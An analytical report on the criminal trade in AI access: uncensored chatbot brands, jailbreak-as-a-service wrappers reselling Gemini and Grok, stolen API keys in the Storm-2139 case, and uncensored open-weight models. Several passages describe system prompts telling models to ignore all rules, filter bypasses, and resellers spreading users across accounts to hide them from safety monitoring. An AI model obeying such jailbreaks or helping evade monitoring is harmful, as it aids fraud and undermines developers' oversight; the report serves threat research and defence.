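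In the 2023 survey, XXXGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT offered free trial copies, known on forums as vouch copies because the people who get them are expected to vouch for the product. Offering a trial was not a sign of quality, since DarkGPT had one of the best scores for code and XXXGPT had the worst. A buyer can quickly learn from a trial whether the chatbot refuses a request, but finding out whether its code works against a real target takes much longer. The seller can also switch to a cheaper model once the customer has paid.

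*Weaponized AI* (2026), a report by the security company Trellix, describes how the seller of the chatbot Apex AI posted, as a sample, a working demonstration of an exploit for the file-compression program WinRAR. The chatbot had supposedly written the exploit, but the seller kept the source code private. The demonstration suggests that the seller had an exploit, but it does not show that the chatbot wrote it or that a customer paying $100 a month could get another like it. The advertisement was unusually modest, warning buyers that the product was "a tool, not a wizard" and that serious work would still require skill.

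With escrow, a third party trusted by both sides holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Criminals use it too. One trader on Exploit who buys stolen Claude logins says in his advertisement that a guarantor is welcome. But WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took cryptocurrency directly through their own websites, and buyers cannot reverse those payments. Escrow is also a poor fit for subscriptions, because the buyer confirms delivery on the first day, while the seller is supposed to keep the service running for a month, a year or life.

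Crypters, programs that disguise malware from antivirus software, are easier for buyers to judge than WormGPT and its imitators. A customer can check a crypter's work in minutes by scanning the file, which gives sellers a good reason to avoid bad work. Trellix found a crypter seller on the Exploit forum who reportedly turned away files he could not disguise properly, apparently to protect his reputation.

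Brand names can also help, because the owner of a well-known name loses future sales by selling something bad under it. Akerlof listed them among the remedies for the problem he described. But this deterrent works only if other people can't use the name, and a criminal can't ask a court to stop them. Anyone could call a chatbot WormGPT and keep the money from its sales, while the other sellers using the name shared the damage to the name's reputation.

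### Services that did answer

Researchers who tested products from these markets have received some useful output. Sophos obtained the source code of a trojan from Luciferus even on the cheapest subscription, so the seller was not reserving malware requests for customers who paid more. The usual signs of quality would have been little help to a buyer, since the account that advertised Luciferus had joined the forum only four months earlier and had published just 21 posts.

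Luciferus therefore seems to deliver its main promise, a chatbot that does not refuse, though nobody has shown that its code works. The seller's claim to have a proprietary model is doubtful. Markovic reports that the researchers think many services making this claim probably use open models with some extra training or instructions. If they are right that Luciferus runs on Qwen, its customers are paying for a product that works but is not the proprietary model the seller advertises.

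When Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, the model immediately produced one, with strong encryption and an optional component for sending stolen data to the attacker. Unit 42 called the program functional but rudimentary, and described its contents but did not report testing it. The buyer would still have had to break into a victim's network, spread the program and collect the ransom.

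There is less evidence about MessiahGPT, which Trellix found on sale on BreachForums. Trellix confirmed that the service was live, offered 50 free questions without registration, and charged from $8 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. Its advertisement promised complete ransomware, phishing kits and instructions for making explosives, and compared it favourably with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Trellix reported no tests of its answers, so the report doesn't show whether the service works as advertised.

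The seller also claimed to have trained MessiahGPT from scratch on dark web material and leaked documents, without teaching it to refuse anything. Trellix calls it "purpose-built" and says it is not simply a jailbroken commercial model, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify the technical claims. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, also treats the claims as unverified and notes that the service's public website now uses more conventional marketing.

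The price makes the claim hard to believe. If MessiahGPT had 200 paying customers, as the leaked service did, and each paid $8, it would earn $1,600 a month. That might cover running a small open-weight model, but it would be far too little to train a large one from scratch.

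## Xanthorox and Kriminal: resold access to commercial models

No outsider has been able to check whether MessiahGPT's seller trained a model. Researchers have learned more about Xanthorox and Kriminal, whose sellers also claimed to be independent. Both services appear to resell access to large AI companies' models. Google has confirmed that Xanthorox used its models, while the evidence about Kriminal comes from its website's code and the chatbot's own answers.

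### What Xanthorox's customers were told

Xanthorox's creator announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on dark web forums in February 2025. He promised custom-built models on dedicated servers, with no connection to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so that nobody else would see a customer's requests. Access through a web page cost $300 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. For $2,500 a year, customers also got custom training of the model, early access to new features, direct contact with the creator and round-the-clock support. He publicly insisted that the service was for security research.

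Sales seem to have been slow at first. Scientific American reported in 2025 that the creator had initially charged $200 a month and had sold at least 13 subscriptions. He had also told his Telegram followers that he was struggling with hardware limits and was using versions of Claude and DeepSeek, which contradicted the advertising.

In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the chatbot for the security company Trend Micro. They asked it for two programs of the kind malware authors use, one to run hidden code on a computer and one to disguise scripts. It wrote both with clear comments, and the researchers judged that both did what they had asked. Xanthorox did much worse when a question needed current information. Its switch for internet access only produced an error message, and it had no information about fairly recent software flaws.

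### How researchers traced Xanthorox to Google

The chatbot readily revealed its system prompt, which told the model to ignore all rules and to play a flirtatious woman. As far as the researchers could tell from its answers, its extra training served the same two purposes. Sancho and colleagues wondered why anyone who controlled their own model would need to jailbreak it. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Xanthorox ran on a rented commercial model, because many downloadable models are also trained to refuse some requests. The leaked "hacker AI" described earlier used the same kind of system prompt on an open-weight Mistral model.

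When the researchers asked which model they were talking to, the chatbot repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. If that was true, customers' requests were going to Google, which runs Gemini on its own infrastructure and releases its downloadable models under a different name, Gemma. But chatbots are often wrong about their own identity, and a deployer can tell one what to answer. The weakest part of the researchers' case is the specific version, Gemini Pro 1.0, which they inferred from the amount of text the chatbot said it could handle at once. They acknowledged that Xanthorox might be using several models.

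After Trend Micro sent Google its findings, Google replied that its own investigation had confirmed that Xanthorox was using Google's models in violation of its policies. This is strong evidence because Google can see which accounts send requests to Gemini, and it had little to gain from admitting that a criminal service had got through its safeguards. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and that its creator had used open-source tools to connect them. This fits what he had told his followers about Claude and DeepSeek.

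Google disabled all the accounts it had linked to Xanthorox, along with the service's projects in AI Studio, the site where programmers build on Gemini. Xanthorox's sales website stayed online. *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), a report by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, included it among four such sites that the company's researchers examined in June 2026. A working website doesn't prove that the chatbot still worked, but a seller with several suppliers can lose one and stay in business.

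The risk of detection by Google may have limited Xanthorox before Google closed any accounts. Sancho and colleagues suggest that Xanthorox had no internet access because visits to malicious sites might have attracted Google's attention. The internet switch may also just have been broken. They argue that anyone who resells a large company's model has to be careful about what customers do with it. Xanthorox's creator banned customers from generating phishing sites, under threat of losing their accounts, but he said this was to comply with the law.

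### Kriminal and its price list

Kriminal's operators sell it on the open web, where it turns up in ordinary Google searches. They advertise it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but in August 2026 ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concluded that it was one, and that most of its answers came from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

The table shows the subscriptions, with the features that SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) lists for each.

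| Tier | Monthly price | Messages a month | Price per message | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – | Standard mode |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents | Adds a "conspiracy" mode |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents | Adds roleplay, web search and a mode for writing code |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents | Adds image generation |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents | Adds four specialised personas |

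Customers can also pay 10 cents a message without subscribing. A dossier on a person or company, compiled from public sources, costs 55 to 90 cents, and tracing a cryptocurrency payment costs 12 cents. The four personas in the Ghost tier cover financial tracing, attack code, document analysis and false identities. These personas probably explain why Ghost costs more per message than the tier below it.

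Kriminal's website claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, but even if they are accurate, the business is small. The message total averages about eight per user, and it would be enough for at most 92 people to use up one month's allowance on the cheapest paid tier.

### How strong the evidence against Kriminal is

ThreatDown's best evidence is code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. The entry for xAI describes Grok as the main engine for all chats. Another is for OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many models through one account. Kriminal's operators use it for Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3. The operators had no obvious reason to plant a false list, since it contradicts their advertising.

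The researchers also asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, and it answered Grok 4. ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive, because operators can make a chatbot give any answer. SecureWorld calls the link to Grok the most defensible finding because two separate methods produced it. Both methods point to the same company but to different models, since the code lists versions of Grok 3. The operators may have upgraded the model without changing the list, or the chatbot may have been wrong about its version.

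The evidence that Kriminal also uses Claude is weaker. Kriminal charges 15 cents a message for a model labeled as Claude in its code, but the chatbot's answers did not confirm that the model is Claude, and the code doesn't show how the operators get access to it.

xAI has not confirmed any of this as Google did for Xanthorox. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), published on the same day as ThreatDown's findings, reported no public word on whether anyone had acted against the accounts behind the service. Grok's terms, which xAI had updated five days earlier, ban both jailbreaking and reselling its output.

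### What customers pay for when the wrapper is free

Kriminal's customers could have got a similar product for free from KawaiiGPT, the wrapper described in the previous section. Several hundred people used it each week, according to figures from its creator that Unit 42 reproduced. The creator discusses running costs in updates for users, so someone other than its users apparently pays for the service.

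Paying customers get convenience as part of the product. KawaiiGPT is quick to set up, but it runs on Linux and users type their requests into a command line. Kriminal needs only a browser and a login, and it connects to popular programming tools. A beginner who has never used a command line might well pay $12.99 to avoid learning how. Rapid7 found that many criminal buyers claim to care most about convenience and a feeling of safety.

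Subscribers to a wrapper also leave the seller to deal with closed accounts and failed jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot directly has to open another account after the developer bans them, and perhaps find another jailbreak. Having the seller do this may be the most useful part of the service, but it is hard to judge in advance, because buyers find out how quickly the seller replaces accounts only after one has closed.

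Buyers are less anonymous than they seem. The model's developer sees the seller's account rather than the buyer's name, and Xanthorox and Kriminal both take cryptocurrency, but the seller can read everything the buyer types. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers of Claude who often store their customers' conversations without permission, and some sell them to other AI companies as training material. Xanthorox's customers were paying $300 a month partly for privacy, but at least some of their requests went to Google.

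Support is the easiest benefit to get elsewhere. Xanthorox included 24-hour support in its $2,500 package, but KawaiiGPT's users could ask one another for help in a Telegram channel, which had 180 members in November 2025.

### Why sellers rent

A seller who wanted an independent model that could compete with Gemini or Claude would have to train one. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that legitimate companies have spent billions of dollars on research and development that criminals can exploit through a jailbreak. Xanthorox, at $300 a month, had sold at least 13 subscriptions when Scientific American wrote about it. It would need nearly 280,000 subscribers for a year to take in $1 billion.

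An account with a developer costs very little by comparison, and sometimes nothing. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers who open large numbers of accounts to collect free trial credit. One of them, Poison Claude, relied on $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service. Its operators accidentally exposed a count of nearly 900 active users. Such resellers offer ordinary access at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, whereas Kriminal's operators sell access with a jailbreak included.

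Software does most of the work of opening the accounts. Kirk, who works for the identity-security company Okta, reports that one AI video company received more than 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses. Other resellers use stolen accounts or keys. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google found average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Even so, an account costs very little compared with training a model.

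Sellers could also download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Sancho and colleagues argue that sellers rent access instead because locally run models cannot match the best commercial ones. This seems to conflict with their guess that Xanthorox used Gemini Pro 1.0, which Google released in December 2023. By 2025, the best open-weight models were clearly better. Either Xanthorox used a newer version of Gemini, or quality was not the main reason for renting.

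The cost of computers is another plausible reason. Operators who rent a model pay only for the requests customers make, while those who run their own servers pay for them even when nobody is using the chatbot. With 13 subscribers, the servers would sit idle most of the time. Kriminal's operators rent even Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, which they could download. ThreatDown expects criminals to depend less on large AI companies as smaller open-weight models improve, but for now these operators still pay someone else to run their models.

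### A few lasting sellers among many short-lived ones

Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that by the end of 2025 the market had settled around a few established sellers, after years in which new brands appeared almost weekly and soon vanished. Most of these sellers offered *jailbreak-as-a-service*, meaning access to a mainstream model with the jailbreak already applied. The researchers found no model that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own machines.

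Xanthorox fits this description. Its shop front was still up in June 2026, 20 months after the first announcement, while the original WormGPT lasted only a few months. But Ciancaglini and Sancho do not count the sellers or list the ones they regard as established, so their conclusion is difficult to test. Rapid7's finding that many familiar names survive only on short-lived rebranded products suggests that most of the market is still unstable.

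A few lasting sellers could easily coexist with many short-lived ones, because a wrapper is cheap to start but harder to keep supplied with accounts. But the established sellers do not seem able to keep newcomers out. In August 2026, ThreatDown described Kriminal as one of the newest and most popular services, and Kriminal's most expensive subscription costs a third of what Xanthorox charged.

### One account with many buyers behind it

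A model developer can cut off a wrapper's buyers by closing the account the wrapper uses to reach the model, but ThreatDown doubts this helps much. Each company that supplies Kriminal sees only its own part of the business. Cloudflare, which carries the site's traffic, cannot tell what the traffic is for, and the payment company cannot tell what a customer bought. The researchers conclude that shutting Kriminal down would take about a dozen separate complaints.

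If ThreatDown is right that Kriminal uses Grok, xAI receives the full text of Kriminal's requests and can recognise abuse without seeing the payments. Kriminal also attaches the same block of instructions to every request, so xAI could search for that text and find the accounts that send it. The operators could reword the instructions, but they would first have to realise that the wording had exposed their accounts.

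Developers have more trouble telling buyers apart when access is resold. Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had written the application in about an hour. A developer that looks for suspicious patterns in an account's history would mistake these customers for one very active user with varied interests. If it closes the account, each of them can go to another reseller.

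Some resellers also spread their customers across many accounts, so that no single account shows the whole business. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in May 2026 that this can hide individual users from safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that replaced each account Anthropic banned with a new one. That network served AI companies trying to copy Claude's abilities, and nobody has shown that Xanthorox or Kriminal had nearly as many accounts.

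Developers can counter such networks by looking for what the accounts have in common. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends analysing the network infrastructure that resellers use. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application, for example, had almost no history to examine, because its operator had created it with a random email address shortly before using it. But its logins came through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

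## Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen accounts

Some resellers run models through other people's accounts or keys, and the owners get the bill. Security researchers call this *LLMjacking*. The cloud security company Sysdig dates the first published cases to mid-2024. In late July of that year, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules forbid. It attributed the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139 and went to court. Most public information about the group comes from Microsoft's allegations in that case.

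### How the scheme allegedly worked

The group used the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for other businesses. OpenAI developed the models, while Microsoft controlled the filters and the accounts. Microsoft accepts only customers who meet its criteria. Most customers identify themselves with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers that their software sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer.

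Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's public announcement says that members of Storm-2139 collected keys that customers had left in public sources, but the complaint says the precise way they got all the keys is unknown. It mentions that thieves can search published code for keys that programmers left there by mistake, or take them in a data breach.

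The complaint also describes two pieces of software. One gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, without writing code. The other passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. Microsoft alleges that the software also helped users get around its content filters, and that users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

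The same kind of software can give access to language models as well as image generators like DALL-E. According to the complaint, two of the defendants, Alan Krysiak and Phát Phùng Tấn, had versions that gave access to several other companies' AI services. A third, Ricky Yuen, allegedly had a version for Google's cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

Microsoft's categories of creators, providers and users correspond roughly to modifiers, deployers and buyers. The creators count as modifiers because their tools bypassed Microsoft's safeguards, even though nobody changed the model's weights.

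The roles overlap. Microsoft calls the four people it names the primary developers of the tools, but its chart of the group shows only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. One of those three, Arian Yadegarnia, allegedly controlled the source code of the image tool, the web page that distributed the tool and a supply of stolen keys. If so, Yadegarnia was both a modifier and a deployer.

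### The customer who gets the bill

Microsoft's chart leaves out the customers whose keys the group took, although they are billed for the model's use. Creators put in their time, providers pay to run their servers, and users may pay a subscription, but none of them pays Microsoft for making the images. Microsoft does not say in its complaint how much the thefts cost the customers whose keys were stolen. It says only that its own losses and the value of the services the defendants obtained each exceeded $5,000, the minimum loss for the computer fraud claim.

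Later cases give a better idea of the sums. Kirk describes a software architect who found $25,000 of unauthorised use on a bill he opened in April 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a study of break-ins investigated by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, describes much larger losses. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026).

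In one of these cases, a reseller offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, while a single victim company was charged almost $1 million. The reseller would have needed roughly 16,000 monthly payments to take in that much. With 900 customers, about as many as the reseller Poison Claude had, that would take nearly a year and a half. The thief can therefore profit while earning only a small fraction of what the victim loses, and has no reason to use the model sparingly.

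The charges can build up before anyone notices. One intruder sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 every second. According to Unit 42, many AI companies do not limit account usage, because a limit might interrupt a customer's work, and they send bills only at intervals. A customer who has set no limit may learn of the theft from the bill. Companies that do not use AI are also at risk. In several cases Mandiant investigated, the victim had never turned on the cloud company's AI services, and the intruder turned them on after breaking in.

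A stolen key can also bring suspicion on its owner. When Microsoft confirms abuse on Azure through its monitoring, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend the customer's access if the abuse is severe or continues. A business could therefore have to explain sexual images that a stranger made. Kirk adds that criminals who attack others through a stolen account are harder to trace, since the records initially lead to the account's owner.

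Customers can reduce these risks by setting spending caps and restricting what each key can do. The reseller avoids its largest expense, computing, because either the customer pays for it or the cloud company forgives the fraudulent bill and absorbs the cost.

### The lawsuit and the reaction to it

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, about five months after it discovered the thefts. It sought damages and court orders to stop the scheme. The amended complaint of February 2025 makes claims under four federal laws:

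- the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for entering Microsoft's computers without permission;
- the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for getting round the measures that protect its software;
- the Lanham Act, a trademark law, for giving a false impression of where something came from;
- the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, for running a criminal enterprise, which according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) involved wire fraud and fraud with access devices.

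Microsoft also makes two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with its property and with its contracts. These claims are mostly about the break-in and the misuse of Microsoft's property. Microsoft is the only plaintiff, so neither the celebrities in the images nor the customers whose keys the group took are seeking damages in this case.

The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the publication of the court papers to 10 January 2025. People on channels Microsoft was watching began guessing who the unnamed defendants were, and one post gave a supposed real first name for "Fiz", the alias Microsoft attributes to Yadegarnia. Others published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One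 email claimed that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users and might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of Azure access. These figures are not reliable, because the sender wanted to get someone else into trouble.

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named Yadegarnia, Krysiak, Yuen and Tấn, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For similar reasons, it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to refile them. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of the group to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

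The outcome of the case is still unclear. Law360's page on it mentions the order to seize the website but no judgment. Even if Microsoft wins, it may struggle to collect damages from people in four places outside the United States. Seizing a website is easier, and Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had authority partly because the group used .org and .net web addresses, and the organisations that manage those endings are based in Reston, Virginia.

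Microsoft says the members' reaction shows how lawsuits can deter such groups. The messages suggest that the people involved were frightened and no longer trusted one another, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone stopped stealing accounts. In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that LLMjacking had clearly increased during the year.

Microsoft's complaint accuses four unnamed users of making abusive images of celebrities. It says that three others, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into the service unlawfully but do not seem to have made anything that broke its content rules. These three may simply have wanted a good model without paying full price, and that kind of demand might also help a trade in stolen accounts grow.

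### Where resellers get their accounts

Much of the 2026 trade supplies ordinary access to mainstream models under their own names, whereas the sellers of wrappers such as Xanthorox and Kriminal claimed to have independent models. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, a customer can buy a subscription, a number of requests, or a number of tokens, the word fragments that AI companies count when they charge for use.

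Some of these accounts are stolen. Thieves find API keys in published code or collect them with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other login data from infected computers. Kirk's team at Okta examined a batch of this data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and included dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user signed in to a website and may let a thief in without a password. Some of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so the batch probably contained fewer usable AI accounts than keys and tokens.

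Attacking one widely used program can expose many keys at once. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP hid credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a program companies use to connect their software to models from several developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose a large number of AI keys because so many organisations used LiteLLM. TeamPCP made money from the credentials it stole in this and similar attacks by working with gangs that extort companies.

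Resellers also open new accounts under false identities to collect free trials or promotional credit, as Poison Claude did. Kirk reports that start-ups can get up to $350,000 in credit from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. A reseller called Ecomagent said that start-up credit was how it could sell unlimited use so cheaply. The company that gave the credit bears the cost of this abuse. No other customer gets a surprise bill to complain about, which may make the abuse harder to notice.

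Some intruders break into a company's cloud servers and run an open-weight model there at the company's expense, instead of stealing an account. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of doing this to hide its requests from the companies that monitor commercial models. Anyone who wants to resell access to Claude or Gemini still needs accounts, because those models are not open-weight.

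### Discounts and rising prices

Resellers' discounts seem to have grown during 2026, although the figures come from different sellers and products. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold access for 40 to 60 percent less than the official price. By September, Kirk was reporting discounts of 70 to 90 percent.

The largest discount comes from an interview with Hultquist that the *Financial Times* published on 26 September. According to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale for as much as 97 percent off. The article compared this with the most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month. At the full discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6.

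Yet the average price of an account more than doubled during the year, according to *From Prompting to Autonomy*, a report that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 8 September. Mitchell writes that the report also found strong growth in demand for stolen logins to Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin.

The price of a stolen account can double and still be far below the official price. If an account costs $200 from the developer and $10 from a thief, the discount is 95 percent. At $20 the discount is still 90 percent, and at $40 it is 80 percent.

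The figures also measure different things. Google's average is for account credentials, while Kirk's discounts are for access through resellers, who can spread the cost of one account over many customers. The 97 percent discount is a maximum, so the cheapest offer can stay the same while the average price rises. The average would also rise if sellers began to offer more of the expensive accounts, even if no account's price rose. Kirk also notes that official prices for using AI have been rising, which lets a reseller charge more while offering the same percentage off.

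### What account closures add to the price

Stolen accounts are cheap partly because they may not last. A developer that notices the abuse will close the account, and the rightful owner may cancel the key. The buyer can't expect a refund from the developer, so some sellers offer what IT之家 describes as guaranteed access, supplying new login details at no extra charge if the developer bans the first account.

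This guarantee covers the main thing buyers cannot judge beforehand, which is whether the login will still work next week. They already know roughly what Claude can do and can check within seconds that the login works, whereas someone who buys a supposedly new criminal chatbot may not know which model it uses or whether its code works. A seller who promises replacements takes on the risk that the login will stop working. Nobody can enforce that promise, though, so buyers have only the seller's reputation to rely on.

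An example with invented numbers shows how account closures affect the price of stolen access. Suppose a developer charges $200 a month for a subscription, and a thief sells stolen logins to a reseller for $5 each. If the developer closes each account after six days, the reseller needs five logins to give a customer a month of access, at a cost of $25. If the developer closes each account after three days, the reseller needs ten, which cost $50. A customer who pays the reseller $50 still gets 75 percent off the official price.

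Account closure therefore makes each month of access more expensive for resellers to supply, and it could make the trade unprofitable if accounts were closed quickly enough or were hard enough to replace. The replacement guarantees suggest that closures happen often enough to worry customers. They also suggest that these sellers expect to find new accounts cheaply, since otherwise they could not afford to keep the promise.

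Prices probably doubled in 2026 mainly because demand grew, not because accounts were being closed faster. If faster closures were the main cause, fewer accounts would probably be on sale, because some thieves would give up or run out of stock. Google instead describes more LLMjacking than before, and Mitchell reports that people who run infostealers have started searching for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain keys. If sellers are working harder to find accounts and prices are still rising, demand must have grown. Google has not published the number of accounts sold, so faster closures may also have contributed.

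An older TechRadar article, *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, reported that criminals were selling more than 400 stolen AI credentials a day for about $15 each. The sellers may have valued the information in an account as much as access to the model, since people type confidential business details into chatbots. That information may still add to the price of a stolen account.

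### Who buys, and why they want mainstream models

Stolen accounts come with the developer's safeguards. Claude will refuse the same requests from a thief as from the account's owner, so a buyer who wants help with a crime still has to get round those refusals. Buyers could avoid them by downloading an uncensored model for free. Many still pay for accounts that may soon close, which suggests that they value the quality of the best mainstream models, although some may only want to avoid buying or renting the computers that a large open-weight model needs.

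Criminals are among the buyers. Sophos found two newcomers on underground marketplaces offering access to several AI models, including one who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Their posts quickly attracted interest, and other users vouched for them. Sophos suggests such offers appeal to criminals who are short of money. Espionage groups have also looked for ways to obtain accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try to use a program that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

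But many buyers probably have no criminal purpose beyond getting access. People in China cannot use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, either because China blocks them or because their developers do not offer them there. Kirk thinks it highly probable that some of these people use this market to get round the restrictions. Some resellers have such professional websites that customers may not realise they are breaking the developer's terms. Rising prices are therefore good evidence of demand for cheap access to leading models, but much weaker evidence of how many buyers intend to commit other crimes.

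For those who do, Hultquist argues that cheap access is an economic advantage, because the organisations they attack pay full price for the same models to defend themselves. At a 90 percent discount, $1,000 buys as much use as $10,000 would at the official rate. A scammer who wants a few phishing emails gains little from this, since even a free account would be enough. The discount matters much more to someone who leaves AI agents running for hours to search for weaknesses, because the full price could limit how many targets they can afford to try.

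## Uncensored open-weight models that anyone can download

Nobody can shut off a downloaded model the way a developer can close a stolen account, and often someone has already trained the model not to refuse requests. Many such models are on Hugging Face, a site where companies, universities and individuals publish models for free. By June 2024, the site hosted more than 700,000 language models.

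*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study by the group that surveyed the 212 applications, identified 11,598 uncensored models there. That count is a reasonable estimate of how many such models people had published, but it is weak evidence of how many criminals wanted them.

### How the researchers counted them

Installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so one computer would have needed more than 13 years to install every model on Hugging Face. The researchers relied on the models' descriptions instead. They searched the site for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for 41 well-known model names, then added models from an online directory and web applications. They found 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets used to train them.

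Many descriptions leave out whether a model refuses anything, but they often name the model it came from and the data its maker used. The researchers linked the models and datasets in a network like a family tree. One model's page, for example, did not mention refusals but listed an uncensored parent and a training set known to contain harmful content. The researchers trained a program on 2,436 models they had already labelled, then used it to classify the others from their own descriptions and those of their relatives. It was right about 99 percent of the time on labelled models held back for testing.

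The program classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models, or 68 percent, as uncensored. The share is high because the researchers searched for such models. Those 11,598 would make up less than 2 percent of all language models on Hugging Face.

The researchers then sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored. They drew only 48 of these at random, 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, though they call all 84 a random sample. The other 36 seem to be models from which those 48 were derived. The check supports the classification, but less strongly than 84 independent draws would.

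It also showed that "uncensored" is a matter of degree. On average, these models answered 69 percent of the requests without using a recognised phrase of refusal, compared with 23 percent for 22 models classed as censored. For requests about malware, the figures were 89 and 30 percent.

Three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of others, leaving about 2,950 that are not. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and in the researchers' tests it barely changed how often a model refused. Even so, the number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

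### What the download counts measure

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the most downloaded model in the class, with nearly 20 million downloads. Mistral published it in 2023 as a *base model*, which has been through the main round of training and continues whatever text it receives. Mistral never trained it to refuse requests, so there were no refusals to remove. It fits the researchers' definition, but programmers have used it as a starting point for ordinary products.

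Other popular models in the class have similar histories. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, and the ten most popular received nearly half of them. Seven of those ten came directly from Mistral or from EleutherAI, which developed GPT-J. None of the ten has "uncensored" in its name. About 92 percent of the 11,598 models had 10,000 downloads or fewer.

Download counts therefore greatly overstate the demand for models that help with crime. They can also miss some of that demand, because a seller who downloads a model once can serve any number of buyers. WormGPT's seller, for example, could have built the whole business on one of GPT-J's 5.9 million downloads.

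### What people use them for

The makers' descriptions give a better idea of what the models are for. The researchers searched these descriptions for keywords and found 3,446 models for sexual role-play, 2,369 for sexual or otherwise explicit stories, 807 for unrestricted coding, and only 413, less than 4 percent of the class, for offensive cybersecurity.

They found a similar pattern in applications. Of 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services, they could identify the models behind 65, and 52 of those used at least one uncensored model. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the researchers found another 229 projects that used uncensored models. Most had harmless purposes. The researchers judged 14 to be malicious, but none of those was for hacking.

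The study's tables list only 57 applications that offer a service the researchers class as malicious (43 on the web and 14 on GitHub), although its abstract mentions "hundreds of malicious applications". Most of the 57 offer sexual role-play or stories, which are often legal when they involve only adults. But about 29 of the 37 role-play sites included characters that people could use to produce text about child sexual abuse, which is a serious problem but a different one from the trade in malware and phishing.

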